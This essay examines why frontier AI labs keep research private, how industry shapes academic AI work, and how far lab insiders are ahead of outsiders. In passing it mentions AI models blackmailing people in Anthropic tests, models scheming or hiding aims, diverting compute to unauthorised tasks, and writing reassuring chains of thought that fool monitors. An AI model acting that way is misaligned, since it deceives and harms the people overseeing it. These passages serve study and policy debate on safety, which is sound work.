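Some people in AI safety have wondered whether secrecy makes independent work altogether ineffective. They argue that the most promising safety research is often inseparable from research on making models more capable, so people who don't know the latest methods can't do it well. That conclusion seems too strong. In the three-stage example, the university's work stops being worth its cost only when the chance of following the useful line falls below 12.5%. The argument is also weaker for some kinds of research.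 Studying the inner workings of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, requires much less inside knowledge than trying to improve how labs train their next model.

### Why labs might hoard safety research

Safety hoarding means keeping safety research private for commercial gain, rather than because it is dangerous or because nobody had time to write it up. The post's author is confident that frontier labs keep some safety research internal but much less sure why, and thinks innocent reasons probably explain most of it.

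Fear of bad publicity has the best support among the proposed motives. A lab that publishes a problem without a solution invites criticism. A former OpenAI employee reported pushback against research that drew attention to existential risks, although a current employee said that OpenAI publishes most of its research on those risks. Former Google DeepMind researchers also told the *Financial Times* that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors. But they were describing its papers in general, so this is weaker evidence about safety research.

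The other motives are conjecture. A lab might want customers to see it as the only safe one. A reader objected that customers care about everyday failures but have little reason to pay a supplier to reduce a risk that all of humanity shares. The author replied that the two problems overlap, because a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks costs the customer money and may also be a sign of something worse. Even so, this motive would mainly lead labs to withhold work that makes products more reliable. So would another suggested motive, that labs keep safety methods private because those methods make models more useful, for example by reducing reward hacking.

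A lab might also hold back a method to get a head start if the law becomes stricter, or wait to publish until the public cares more about safety. The author admits that waiting risks letting another lab publish first. The post's most troubling suggestion is that a lab might hide a safety method that is too expensive to use, so that nobody can criticise it for not using it. The post gives no example, but if this happened, outsiders might never learn that the method existed, and academics who could have made it cheaper would not know to try.

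Labs may also keep quiet for fear of antitrust law, which restricts collusion between competitors. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this fear may keep them from sharing safety work. It could do so even if it is unfounded. In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on what coordination the law allows. The legal risk seems to be a reason to avoid private exchanges between labs, but a poor reason to withhold a paper that anyone can read.

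Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Few details of how this works are public, and an exchange limited to member companies does little for university researchers.

Keeping research secret may not benefit the company that does it. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) studied papers that US public companies published between 1990 and 2012. The companies' own patents cited only 7% of these papers directly, but they cited outside research that built on another 33%. For example, two IBM researchers discovered a high-temperature superconductor in 1986. Sixteen IBM patents, worth an estimated $146 million, cited their paper. Another 563 IBM patents, worth about $1.9 billion, cited outside research that followed from it.

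A good paper attracts outside research and also leads to patents, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other. To account for this, Shvadron used the fact that papers got more attention when they happened to share a journal issue with work by prominent scientists. When papers attracted more outside research for this reason, their companies later invested more in science, did better at patenting and kept more of their researchers.

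The benefits were larger in new fields, and where companies had their own research capabilities and held intellectual property rights. AI labs fit most of this description, but they seem to rely more on secrecy than on patents. A rival with as many chips could also adopt an outside improvement just as quickly. Shvadron's results weaken the commercial case for secrecy, but they don't show that a frontier lab would gain by publishing.

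### Crash data from self-driving cars

The clearest evidence that companies treat safety knowledge as a commercial asset comes from another industry, self-driving cars. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked why developers rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations by video for 50 to 90 minutes each, recruiting them through professional networks. Three had academic affiliations. The participants worked with the data and spoke as employees, so the study shows how staff think about sharing, which may differ from company policy.

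Participants feared that the data would reveal how their companies made cars safer. A competitor could learn what a company counts as dangerous, how its sensors and machine-learning systems work, and where its cars fail. One participant's team looked for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist hit by a car usually ends up there. Anyone given the resulting recordings could work out the method. Another participant said some data came from prototypes that had never reached production. The recordings could also raise legal liability questions, since many of the incidents involved drivers breaking the law.

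Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy, which earlier studies had named as a major obstacle to sharing, may be just an excuse. Most of these participants already blurred people's faces. The reasons AI labs give for secrecy may likewise not be the ones that matter most to them.

The participants knew that secrecy was wasteful. One described test cars from different companies driving around the San Francisco Bay Area, collecting the same data again and again. Academics reconstruct crashes from police reports or invent them in simulators. None of the participants said they used outside crash data to design their cars, though a few used public datasets to compare the performance of algorithms. This is close to what we would expect if secrecy wastes outside research, because outsiders are working hard on substitutes for data that insiders already have.

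Twelve interviews are a small sample, and all of them reflect a Western point of view. People who agree to talk to researchers they know may also be more open than their colleagues, so the study may understate the reluctance to share. Applying the results to AI is a bigger problem. A car company has to show that its vehicle is safe before it can sell rides, so safety is much more a part of its product than it is of a chatbot. Crash recordings are also hard to separate from the design knowledge they contain, whereas a lab can often describe a safety problem without releasing its data. The study makes it more plausible that AI labs hoard safety knowledge, but it isn't evidence that they do.

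### When silence is justified

Misuse is the strongest reason for secrecy. Suppose a lab finds a reliable way to make a released model help with cyberattacks. Publishing the method might help a hundred researchers, but it would also help people who want to carry out attacks, and the lab could not take it back. AI Frontiers notes that dangerous abilities in hacking and weapon design appear first in unreleased models. A lab may therefore discover a method of attack long before anyone has a defence.

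Often this justifies only a delay. If the model runs on the lab's own computers, the lab can fix the weakness and then publish. If the model is open-weight, nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded, so the details may have to stay secret for good. Even then, the lab can usually say what type of safeguard failed. Complete silence makes sense when an attacker could work out the method just from knowing that it works, though the lab could still inform a few trusted outsiders.

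Safety research can also speed up AI development. Researchers intended reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, to make models behave as people want. It also helped make chatbots profitable, and the profits paid for more capable models. One of the post's readers thought that much of the labs' safety work has this problem, especially scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise models more capable than themselves. A lab that fears a race has a legitimate reason to withhold such work. But it will probably use the method itself, which gives it a commercial reason for secrecy too, and outsiders can't tell which reason decided the matter. Redacting the method from a paper helps little if the method is the whole finding.

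Trade secrets help pay for the research. A lab that gave away all its methods would probably earn less and have less to spend on safety, while competitors that spent nothing on safety would get the benefit for free. This is a good reason to withhold training recipes and commercial data. News of a failure can also be worth a lot to a competitor. Knowing that a rival's monitor missed something doesn't give anyone a product, but many participants in the self-driving study said that finding the right problem could take more time and money than solving it. A lab could therefore reasonably wait to disclose a failure until others were likely to have found the problem themselves. That delay should get shorter as the danger to the public grows.

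Writing a good paper takes weeks that staff could spend on the next problem, and many advances are small engineering improvements that no conference would accept. This justifies publishing fewer papers, but it is a weaker reason to share nothing, because a short note about an approach that a lab tried and abandoned could save another group months of work. These notes also take work, since someone has to check each one for dangerous details and trade secrets, and a failure may need a page of explanation before readers can tell whether it applies to them.

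If a lab announces a frightening early result that turns out to be wrong, people may ignore the next warning. Even a careful report can be misread. Anthropic published tests in which its Claude models blackmailed people or contacted the authorities about users' wrongdoing. One of the post's readers complained that the press had punished the company for its openness. Another thought Anthropic had presented the behaviour as desirable, and a third replied that the company's report had called the more extreme cases concerning. The post's author suggests keeping such results private briefly while the lab investigates. That is reasonable if the lab sets a publication date in advance, because otherwise it could keep delaying to run one more experiment.

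The last reason is that models learn from published text. The AI researcher Alex Turner has warned of "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which a model trained on many claims that AIs behave badly becomes more likely to behave badly itself. This is a weak argument for silence, because developers can filter such papers out of their training data. Turner himself doesn't think pessimists should stop sharing their views, and he doubts that self-censorship would make a difference among trillions of words. The case for keeping a safety test's exact questions private is stronger, because a model that saw them in training might pass for that reason alone.

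Each of these reasons is sometimes valid, but outsiders have to trust the lab that gives it. The post suggests that auditors could examine unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement. A law requiring labs to publish their safety research might backfire, because they could label it as something else or do less of it.

Labs could list the problems they are working on and the approaches they have abandoned, without giving results. This would reveal something about their plans, but far less than a paper would. The list would have to include roughly how many people were working on each problem. Otherwise outsiders might leave a problem alone because it was on the list, even if only one person at the lab was working on it for a day a week.

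## The case that outsiders should choose their own problems

If the labs published a list of the problems they were working on, with the number of staff on each, many outside researchers would probably treat it as a list of what to study. Students would pick topics from it because they want jobs at the labs, and reviewers would ask why a paper on anything else mattered. A few companies would then set the research agenda for people they don't employ.

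This view holds that universities are useful because they study questions companies have no reason to ask, such as whether a product harms people who never bought it. It also holds that secrecy is not the main fault in the division of labour, so better information sharing won't fix it and could make it worse. Most of the support for this position comes from work on how companies influence science in general, and little of it deals directly with what would happen if AI labs disclosed more.

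### Seventeen interviews about influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, studied how the AI industry influences US policy. One route they considered was academic capture, in which companies influence academics, who may then influence policymakers. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics, a foundation's grantmakers and people from think tanks, four of them in Europe. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

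Academic capture came up as an important route of influence in ten of the interviews. Interviewees said that companies can steer what a university lab studies through money and computing power, because academics who need a company's machines tend to do research that is useful to it. Companies can also promote academics who already agree with them, by endowing professorships for them or paying other people to do their teaching. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and said that a large percentage had.

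Agenda-setting came up even more often, in 15 interviews, but interviewees meant influence over what policymakers discuss, so the count is weak evidence about research topics. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military with the military's own statistics, which it knows better than anyone and can produce more of. Academics who take on a lab's problem and measure progress the lab's way are at a similar disadvantage.

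The study shows that informed people worry about academic capture, but it doesn't measure how much capture occurs. Wei and colleagues chose interviewees partly for convenience and asked them only about harmful influence. They also showed interviewees a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

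### Who sets the benchmarks

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson measured industry's growing share of AI research in a 2023 paper in *Science*. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. On 20 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, companies had the leading model, alone or with a university, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. About 70% of new AI PhDs were going into industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier. Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025 showed that industry still dominated.

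Companies build most of the models, and benchmarks are one way they can also come to control which questions researchers study, because a benchmark defines a problem and what counts as progress on it. In *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, Ahmed told Eastwood that if industry's benchmarks prevail, postdoctoral researchers are more likely to follow industry "instead of thinking about things differently". He and Thompson feared that work on public health or fairness would be neglected because it makes little money.

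Thompson also doubted that AI research can split into stages the way drug research does. A university can identify a target for a new drug and leave the clinical trials to a company, but developers who want to add something to ChatGPT have to build on the whole existing model, which OpenAI owns. If he is right, the economic case for starting projects in universities is weaker in AI, because that case assumes one stage can end before another begins. But his example concerns additions to a finished product. The MIT-led work on algorithmic progress used very small models and still produced a finding about large ones.

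Thompson didn't think industry research was bad, since it brings cheaper and better products. The *Science* paper asked that universities have the means to audit companies' models and build alternatives in the public interest, not that they do a fixed share of the work.

### Influence without dishonesty

Direct company funding is less common than these figures might suggest. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with acknowledged company funding rose to 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022.

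These counts are a lower bound, and they leave out NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, because it was missing from the database. They also miss ties from earlier in a career. Although most papers have no company sponsor, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reproduces a finding by Abdalla and Abdalla that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them.

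A company can change a field without changing anyone's mind, by funding researchers whose honest views already suit it and then leaving them alone. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. As a made-up example, suppose that 50 researchers study how a product's design causes harm and another 50 study how users misuse it. The company funds 20 of the second group, and each of them can then train two successors instead of one. The next generation has 50 people studying design and 70 studying users. If the company keeps funding the same proportion of those who study users, they will make up about two-thirds of the generation after that, even though nobody has done anything dishonest.

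Social media research is somewhat similar. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry links in 49% of the published research it covered. The links were concentrated in work on why users share misinformation and sparse in work on the platforms' own dynamics, and there were nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing as on platform dynamics. This fits the idea that companies draw attention away from their products, but by its own account the paper can't prove it. Companies may instead have funded a subject that was already popular.

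The AI equivalent might be a field that studies how to make the next model behave well but neglects how current models affect their users. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that companies' research already leans towards problems that arise before release. That could be a sensible division of work if academics cover the rest, but it becomes a problem if academics copy the companies' priorities.

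### What insiders may overlook

Lab staff can also misidentify the bottleneck. A team that believes its lead comes from a secret training method has little reason to read a university paper about a different approach, and some reason to hope the paper is wrong. Staff who remember critics being wrong about AI may dismiss the next critic too quickly. If outsiders adopt the labs' list of problems, they also adopt its mistakes and are less likely to notice them.

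Suppose the labs name the right bottleneck 70% of the time and all ten outside groups in a field follow them. In the other 30% of cases, nobody works on the real problem. If two of the groups choose for themselves, the field gives up a fifth of its outside effort when the labs are right, but gets some chance of finding the real problem when they are wrong. That chance depends on how well the two groups choose, and people who make this argument tend to assume they choose well.

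There is little direct evidence of such blind spots. Gnewuch and colleagues found that industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded work only 2% more often than other papers did, and that they tended to cite recent research. Academics with company grants probably wrote many of these papers, and they may not think like a lab's own staff.

There is better evidence that an outside group can do well by putting its effort somewhere else. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, performed comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. HAI credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. But the comparison is narrow, and it doesn't show that any lab had overlooked the value of good data.

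In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create deep learning, writes that he minimised colleagues' warnings for a long time because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this "the trap of motivated reasoning" and warns people at the labs about it. But Bengio was a university professor when he ignored those warnings. A reputation built on a method may make its faults harder to see, just as a salary from a lab may.

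### Knowing the bottleneck and declining to work on it

A researcher can know what is holding a lab back and still decide to work on something else. Suppose someone building a monitor for single actions in the summer of 2026 had known what OpenAI had learned about such monitors. She could have joined the search for a better one, or left monitoring to the labs and studied whether people want software to act for them for days at a time. The information would have kept her from wasting effort on her original project, but she would still have had to choose the next one.

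Ignorance wouldn't have protected her independence either. Outsiders who know only what the labs publish still tend to follow them, because the labs' papers and benchmarks are what they see. They also see only a selection of the results, and an independent critic especially needs to know about the failures. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a Facebook study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. They know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, so outsiders can't tell whether this was the company's first attempt or only the first that seemed to work.

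The research on industry influence therefore supports disclosure by the labs more than it supports outsiders keeping their distance from what the labs know. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' historical examples include asbestos companies that kept quiet about lung damage they noticed among their own workers, and an oil company that did not disclose its accurate forecasts of global warming. In those cases independent science suffered because companies disclosed too little. Similarly, in nine of the 17 interviews, the policy experts named companies' control of information, usually by withholding it, as an important means of influence.

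The same is true of blind spots. To find a mistake in a lab's thinking, an outsider has to know what the lab thinks.

This reply is weaker for people who want to work at a lab. A tenured professor can ignore a list of bottlenecks much more easily than a doctoral student can, since most AI PhDs go into industry and the list shows what employers want. More disclosure could narrow what students study even if they all chose freely. But students already guess at what the labs want, and those who guess wrong can end up with neither the job nor a useful thesis. Better careers outside the labs would help more than withholding the list.

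Some academics turn the labs down. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, of Stanford and the University of Texas, describe friends and colleagues leaving universities for what they call the "Silicon Tower". People there use models that are months ahead of the public's. OpenAI says that AI agents there do 3.1 days of work for each day its median researcher works. Chandar and Frazier worry that as professors and students leave, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. They argue for staying independent, but they also start from the premise that knowledge is power, and they object to how few people have that knowledge.

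### When the lab can withdraw its favour

The argument still largely holds where researchers depend on a lab's goodwill. A lab that publishes a finding gains no influence over any particular reader. If it tells only ten trusted academics, all ten know it could leave any of them out next time, which gives the lab influence even if it sets no conditions. Similarly, a researcher who needs the lab's permission or grant money for her next experiment may avoid an awkward question without being asked to.

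Private disclosure is sometimes the only safe kind, but it means the people best placed to criticise the lab also have the most to lose by doing so.

A study's statistical standards can also favour the company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare Meta's internal study of benefits to users' well-being with its collaborative studies of the 2020 US election. The internal study used a threshold of *p* < 0.1, a lenient standard for ruling out chance. The election studies used a stricter standard, which corrected for the number of outcomes tested. In one of them, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump. The *p*-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant, though it would have met the well-being study's threshold.

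Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, so the lenient study may be the one at fault. But a reader who saw only one of the two studies would have no reason to suspect that the standard had changed.

Wei and colleagues propose funding from outside industry, academic access to computing power and data, and more careers outside companies. These measures would help researchers who can work with open-weight models more than those who need an unreleased model, which only its developer can provide. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* points out that scientific institutions already share power over research through committees that allocate resources and advisory boards that set priorities. A similar committee could decide which outside projects get to use a lab's models, so that critics would not have to ask the lab. But many of its members would probably have had industry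 ties, and the lab would still decide which models to offer.

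## How far ahead people inside the labs are

The more a lab's staff know that an outside researcher doesn't, the more valuable the lab's goodwill is to her. The size of this gap also matters for the argument about secrecy, since outsiders who are a few weeks behind will waste far less work than those who are years behind. Nobody has measured the gap properly. The most explicit estimate is in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

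### Months of foresight

Shlegeris estimates that the private information he would learn by joining a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would be as useful to him as knowing today everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now. He counts only information that helps AI go well.

The crystal ball shows published work, news and rumours about every company, whereas an employee sees only part of one company's work, because labs keep some projects from most of their own staff. Shlegeris guesses that a technical job at a lab would close more than half of the knowledge gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive.

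The 2.5 months is the amount of useful private information a lab job would reveal, divided by the amount that reaches well-connected outsiders each month. Suppose that ten useful facts reach these outsiders each month, and that a lab job would reveal 25 private facts of the same value. The job then provides 2.5 months of foresight, even if those 25 facts never come out. So the figure doesn't mean that what OpenAI knows today will be public in ten weeks. If only five useful facts reached outsiders each month, the figure would rise to five months, even though the lab's secrets hadn't changed.

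Shlegeris based his estimate on judgement and conversation, and says he isn't very sure of it. He writes that it is close to the median view of the lab staff he has asked, but doesn't say how many he asked or how he chose them. They are presumably people who already talk to him, so they may overestimate how much most outsiders know. The estimate is also for someone in his own position. Lab researchers often tell him things that their employers are happy for him to know, and a few have told him what sounded like important secrets. A doctoral student with no friends at the labs would need to see further into the future than he would to match a lab job.

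### Which inside knowledge matters most

Shlegeris ranks safety practice first. Lab staff know which problems come up when they train a current model to behave as intended, and how colleagues handle them and prevent misuse. His main example is character training, which gives a model a consistent personality and values. Little is public about how frontier labs do it, or how they combine it with reinforcement learning, in which a model gets better at tasks such as coding through trial and reward. These details could matter to a researcher who studies scheming, where a model hides its real aims from its developers. Without them, she might build a small scheming model to test detection methods but train it in an order of stages that no lab uses.

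One reader of the post asked why labs would guard character training, since it seems less commercially sensitive than methods that make models more capable. Another replied that it is already fairly open, because OpenAI writes about the specification for its models' behaviour and Anthropic has written about its models' characters. Outsiders can learn from a specification what a lab was aiming for, but not what data it used or what went wrong along the way.

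Shlegeris knows some lab employees whose views on the risk of misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) changed moderately after they learned how labs train models and handle misalignment. Others told him that the private information hadn't made much difference. This is probably the most direct evidence in the post, and it is consistent with insiders being only modestly ahead, though people don't always know what changed their minds.

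Lab staff can use their own company's models before release and learn what they can do, but they know much less about other companies' models. DeepSeek's V3 was much better than most people, including employees of US labs, had expected. Staff can also misjudge their own products. According to Shlegeris, the reaction to ChatGPT surprised even the people who had worked on it.

He ranks algorithms last. He thinks no publicly known change to the design of language models since GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, is important for understanding alignment. That ranking suits his focus on safety, but a researcher who wants to make training cheaper would probably rank algorithms first, and for her the gap could be much longer than 2.5 months.

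He makes an exception even for safety, where he would like to know more about how labs train reasoning models. These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Even if a lab rewards only the final answer, the same parameters produce both the answer and the chain of thought, so a model that learns to write reassuring answers may also start to write reassuring reasoning. Outsiders can't judge how strong this effect is without knowing what the lab rewarded. An outsider who builds such a monitor has to assume that the effect is small, while people at the lab may already know whether it is.

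### What the measure leaves out

One reader argued that even complete access to a lab's internal information would teach an outsider less than running experiments there or questioning the people who had run them. A crystal ball that shows only information can't capture this tacit knowledge. Shlegeris also deliberately excluded the advantage of using the newest models to speed up one's own research. His 2.5 months therefore covers only part of what a researcher gains by joining a lab.

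Another reader wrote that people inside a lab think about and work on an idea for years before the lab knows whether it will succeed. Many of these ideas fail, but the reader found them a much better guide than Twitter posts. For a student choosing a thesis topic, ten ideas that insiders take seriously may be more useful than early news of one result, even if only three of them work out. Shlegeris's measure covers all private information, so it should include such ideas. But his examples are mostly things a lab had already found out, and he may have given too little weight to ideas that were still unproven.

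Working at a lab can also make people less well informed. Staff who are sure they know the secret to some capability may disregard outside research on it, just as established companies have often known about a start-up and dismissed it as irrelevant. This would make the job less valuable, and the staff affected would be slow to notice.

### Cases with dates

Shlegeris gives several examples of things that insiders knew first. Other sources supply dates for two of them.

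| Case | Inside the labs | In public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model | Training finished in August 2022 | Release on 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Reasoning work behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | Project under way by November 2023 | Release on 12 September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Better scaling laws for training | Known at OpenAI and Anthropic, date not public | DeepMind's paper in 2022 | Unknown |

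OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the company's account of the model's risks, gives the August date for GPT-4, and *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) gives the release date. Shlegeris would have liked to know during those seven months that the model was more intelligent than people had reason to expect. But OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 that August, and more than 50 helped it study the model's risks. So a few outsiders did see the model early, though they presumably couldn't discuss it. OpenAI also kept changing the model until its release, so even its staff didn't know in August exactly what the public would get.

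The o1 interval starts with a leak, which Reuters reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Its two unnamed sources said staff had written to the board about a powerful discovery. After Reuters contacted the company, OpenAI acknowledged a project called Q* in an internal email, and Fortune (2023) wrote that the system could reportedly ace basic mathematical tests. Ten months later OpenAI released o1, which staff had called "Strawberry" (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*). Shlegeris treats Q* as the start of the work on o1.

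The research must have started before the leak, so insiders had probably known about it for more than ten months. But anyone who followed the news knew throughout those ten months that OpenAI was working on mathematical reasoning. They didn't know the method, which was reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the method. If so, a lab can't always tell which parts of its knowledge are secret.

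The third case concerns scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance changes with its size, training data and training computing power. The law OpenAI published in 2020 implied that a developer with more computing power should use most of it for a larger model. DeepMind's researchers showed in 2022 that this was wrong. Their Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters, compared with 280 billion in an earlier DeepMind model, but it was trained on about four times as much text and performed better with the same amount of computing power. A university group that followed OpenAI's law between 2020 and 2022 would have trained models that were too large on too little data.

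Shlegeris says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew this before DeepMind published. The Decoder's *OpenAI: First insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future* (2021) contains a hint of it, in remarks that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made at an online meeting. Altman said GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need significantly more computing power, which is roughly what the new law recommends. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had worked out the law. Altman credited better data, algorithms and fine-tuning, and the report relied on a participant's notes, which were taken offline at his request.

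Early news can also be wrong, and planning a research project around it can then be worse than having heard nothing. The head of the chip company Cerebras had said, after talking to OpenAI, that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. Altman told the meeting that OpenAI was not aiming for that. According to the same notes, he also said that GPT-4 would work only with text, but the finished model could work with images too.

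Shlegeris also thinks, though he gives no dates, that OpenAI staff learned long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not be enough for massive gains in capability. At least one outside forecast of AI's development relied partly on such gains. This may have been the most harmful secret for outsiders, because they were left working from a false assumption.

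Both dated intervals are much longer than 2.5 months. They are consistent with his estimate because he chose them as examples of big secrets, and he suspects that there are fewer big secrets now. Competition pushes labs to release models soon after they finish testing them. Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos when he wrote, but it published test results a month after staff started using the model. OpenAI's long-running model is a counterexample, since it was still in limited internal use months after OpenAI announced its result on Erdős's conjecture.

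### Why the lag of open-weight models is a different number

Shlegeris also argues that labs can't have many important secrets because open-weight models are not far behind. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap on that index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months.

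Open-weight models lag closed models by less at hacking than they did through most of 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) puts the lag at about seven months.

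These numbers measure the time between two releases, not the information gap. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight developer matches it in August. The lag is four months, but the lab's staff have known since January what such a model can do. The lag can also overstate the gap if the open-weight developer already knew how to build the model and was waiting for chips.

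Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, lets a developer copy much of a model's ability without learning how the original developer achieved it. Shlegeris concedes that the lag therefore understates how far behind the open-weight developers' algorithms are. British and US government institutes later tested how well models could turn 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was far behind the leading US models. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible explanation. A model that learned largely from another model's answers might do well on common tasks and still fail at the hardest ones.

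One reader of Shlegeris's post believed that labs had kept many trade secrets and couldn't reconcile this with such a short lag. Perhaps distillation mattered more than Shlegeris thought, the open models were worse than they seemed, or the secrets weren't very important. Another reader suspected that open-weight developers were more likely to train on the test questions. We can't tell from the lag which of them is right. We also learn almost nothing from it about safety practice, the area Shlegeris ranks first, because people who download a model don't get a record of what went wrong during its training.

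### Why lab and academic researchers disagree

If lab staff have seen important private evidence, their opinions might differ from those of outsiders. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports such a difference in researchers' views on whether AI will automate AI research and whether an intelligence explosion might follow, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate.

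The researchers invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Seven participants worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, and nine were academics, including five doctoral students. The others worked for other companies or non-profits.

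Most of the lab researchers saw a clear path of steady improvement towards AI that does AI research. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Everyone at a lab said their colleagues regularly discussed the subject, while many academics had given it little thought.

The sample is small and not random. Field developed the categories alone, and Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted participants by opinion from the transcripts for the study's charts. Field and colleagues did not measure how closely a second coder would have agreed. The groups have only seven and nine people, so moving two of them to another category could change the results considerably.

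One of the main results also appears in two versions. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In the section on deployment, 10 of the 20 participants with a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal. Even adding the six who gave a mixed answer makes only 16. The abstract's wording also covers governments and a gradual trend, which may explain the difference, but Field and colleagues don't reconcile the two counts. The lower count is safer to use because the question behind it is clearer.

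Lab staff may have seen more. A former lab researcher put the divide down largely to first-hand experience of how fast models have improved. But the study's four former lab researchers had mixed views on the path ahead. If private knowledge were the whole explanation, they should have sounded more like current staff. This is a weak test, though. Their knowledge may be out of date, or people with doubts may be more likely to leave.

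Believers are probably also more likely to join a lab in the first place. Incentives push the two groups further apart. Sceptical participants pointed out that labs answer to investors and gain from exaggerating what their models can do. Academics have to satisfy reviewers, and one participant said anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion at a university risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought academics were afraid of losing funding if they discussed it.

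Selection and incentives probably explain more of the divide than secrets do. Some of the evidence participants cited is public, such as measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Shlegeris's contacts also said that seeing private information changed their minds moderately at most. Separating the causes would require questioning researchers before they join a lab and again a year later, along with similar researchers who stay at universities. Those who join should change their minds soon after they arrive if private knowledge matters most, but should already differ from the others before they join if selection matters most.

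### When labs use unreleased models for their own research

Shlegeris expects the gap between insiders and outsiders to shrink for a while and then perhaps grow much larger. It shrinks as long as rival labs are close, because a lab that holds back its best model loses customers. But if one lab's models start to speed up its research, that lab may pull ahead and no longer need to release new models so soon. It can then use its best model to build the next one while outsiders study an older model.

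Participants in the interviews by Field and colleagues gave similar reasons. In 12 transcripts, they said a release could help competitors. In ten, they mentioned limited computing power, since chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. One former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research work worth $1 million in salaries. At that rate, a lab would have to charge very high prices before it preferred serving customers to doing research. But participants also mentioned financial pressure to release in ten transcripts, and a few doubted that any lab could keep its lead while staff change jobs and rivals make the same discoveries.

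If research inside a lab speeds up, outsiders will miss more progress even if they are no further behind in time. For example, if a lab starts making three months' progress, at the old rate, every month, an outsider who is 2.5 months behind will be missing 7.5 months of progress at that rate. A year-long university project could be out of date several times over before it is finished. Shlegeris warns that being even two months behind might make much of an outsider's research irrelevant, and that the public might get its say only after labs had made irreversible decisions.

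Researchers may also learn less from public releases than they used to. Labs increasingly sell finished agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which carry out a whole task for the user. Shlegeris expects outsiders to learn less about the underlying model from these products than from direct access to it. A lab could therefore release everything promptly and still leave researchers unsure how its models work. Labs would also widen the gap by releasing models in stages to selected users or by embargoing papers.

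### How to measure the gap

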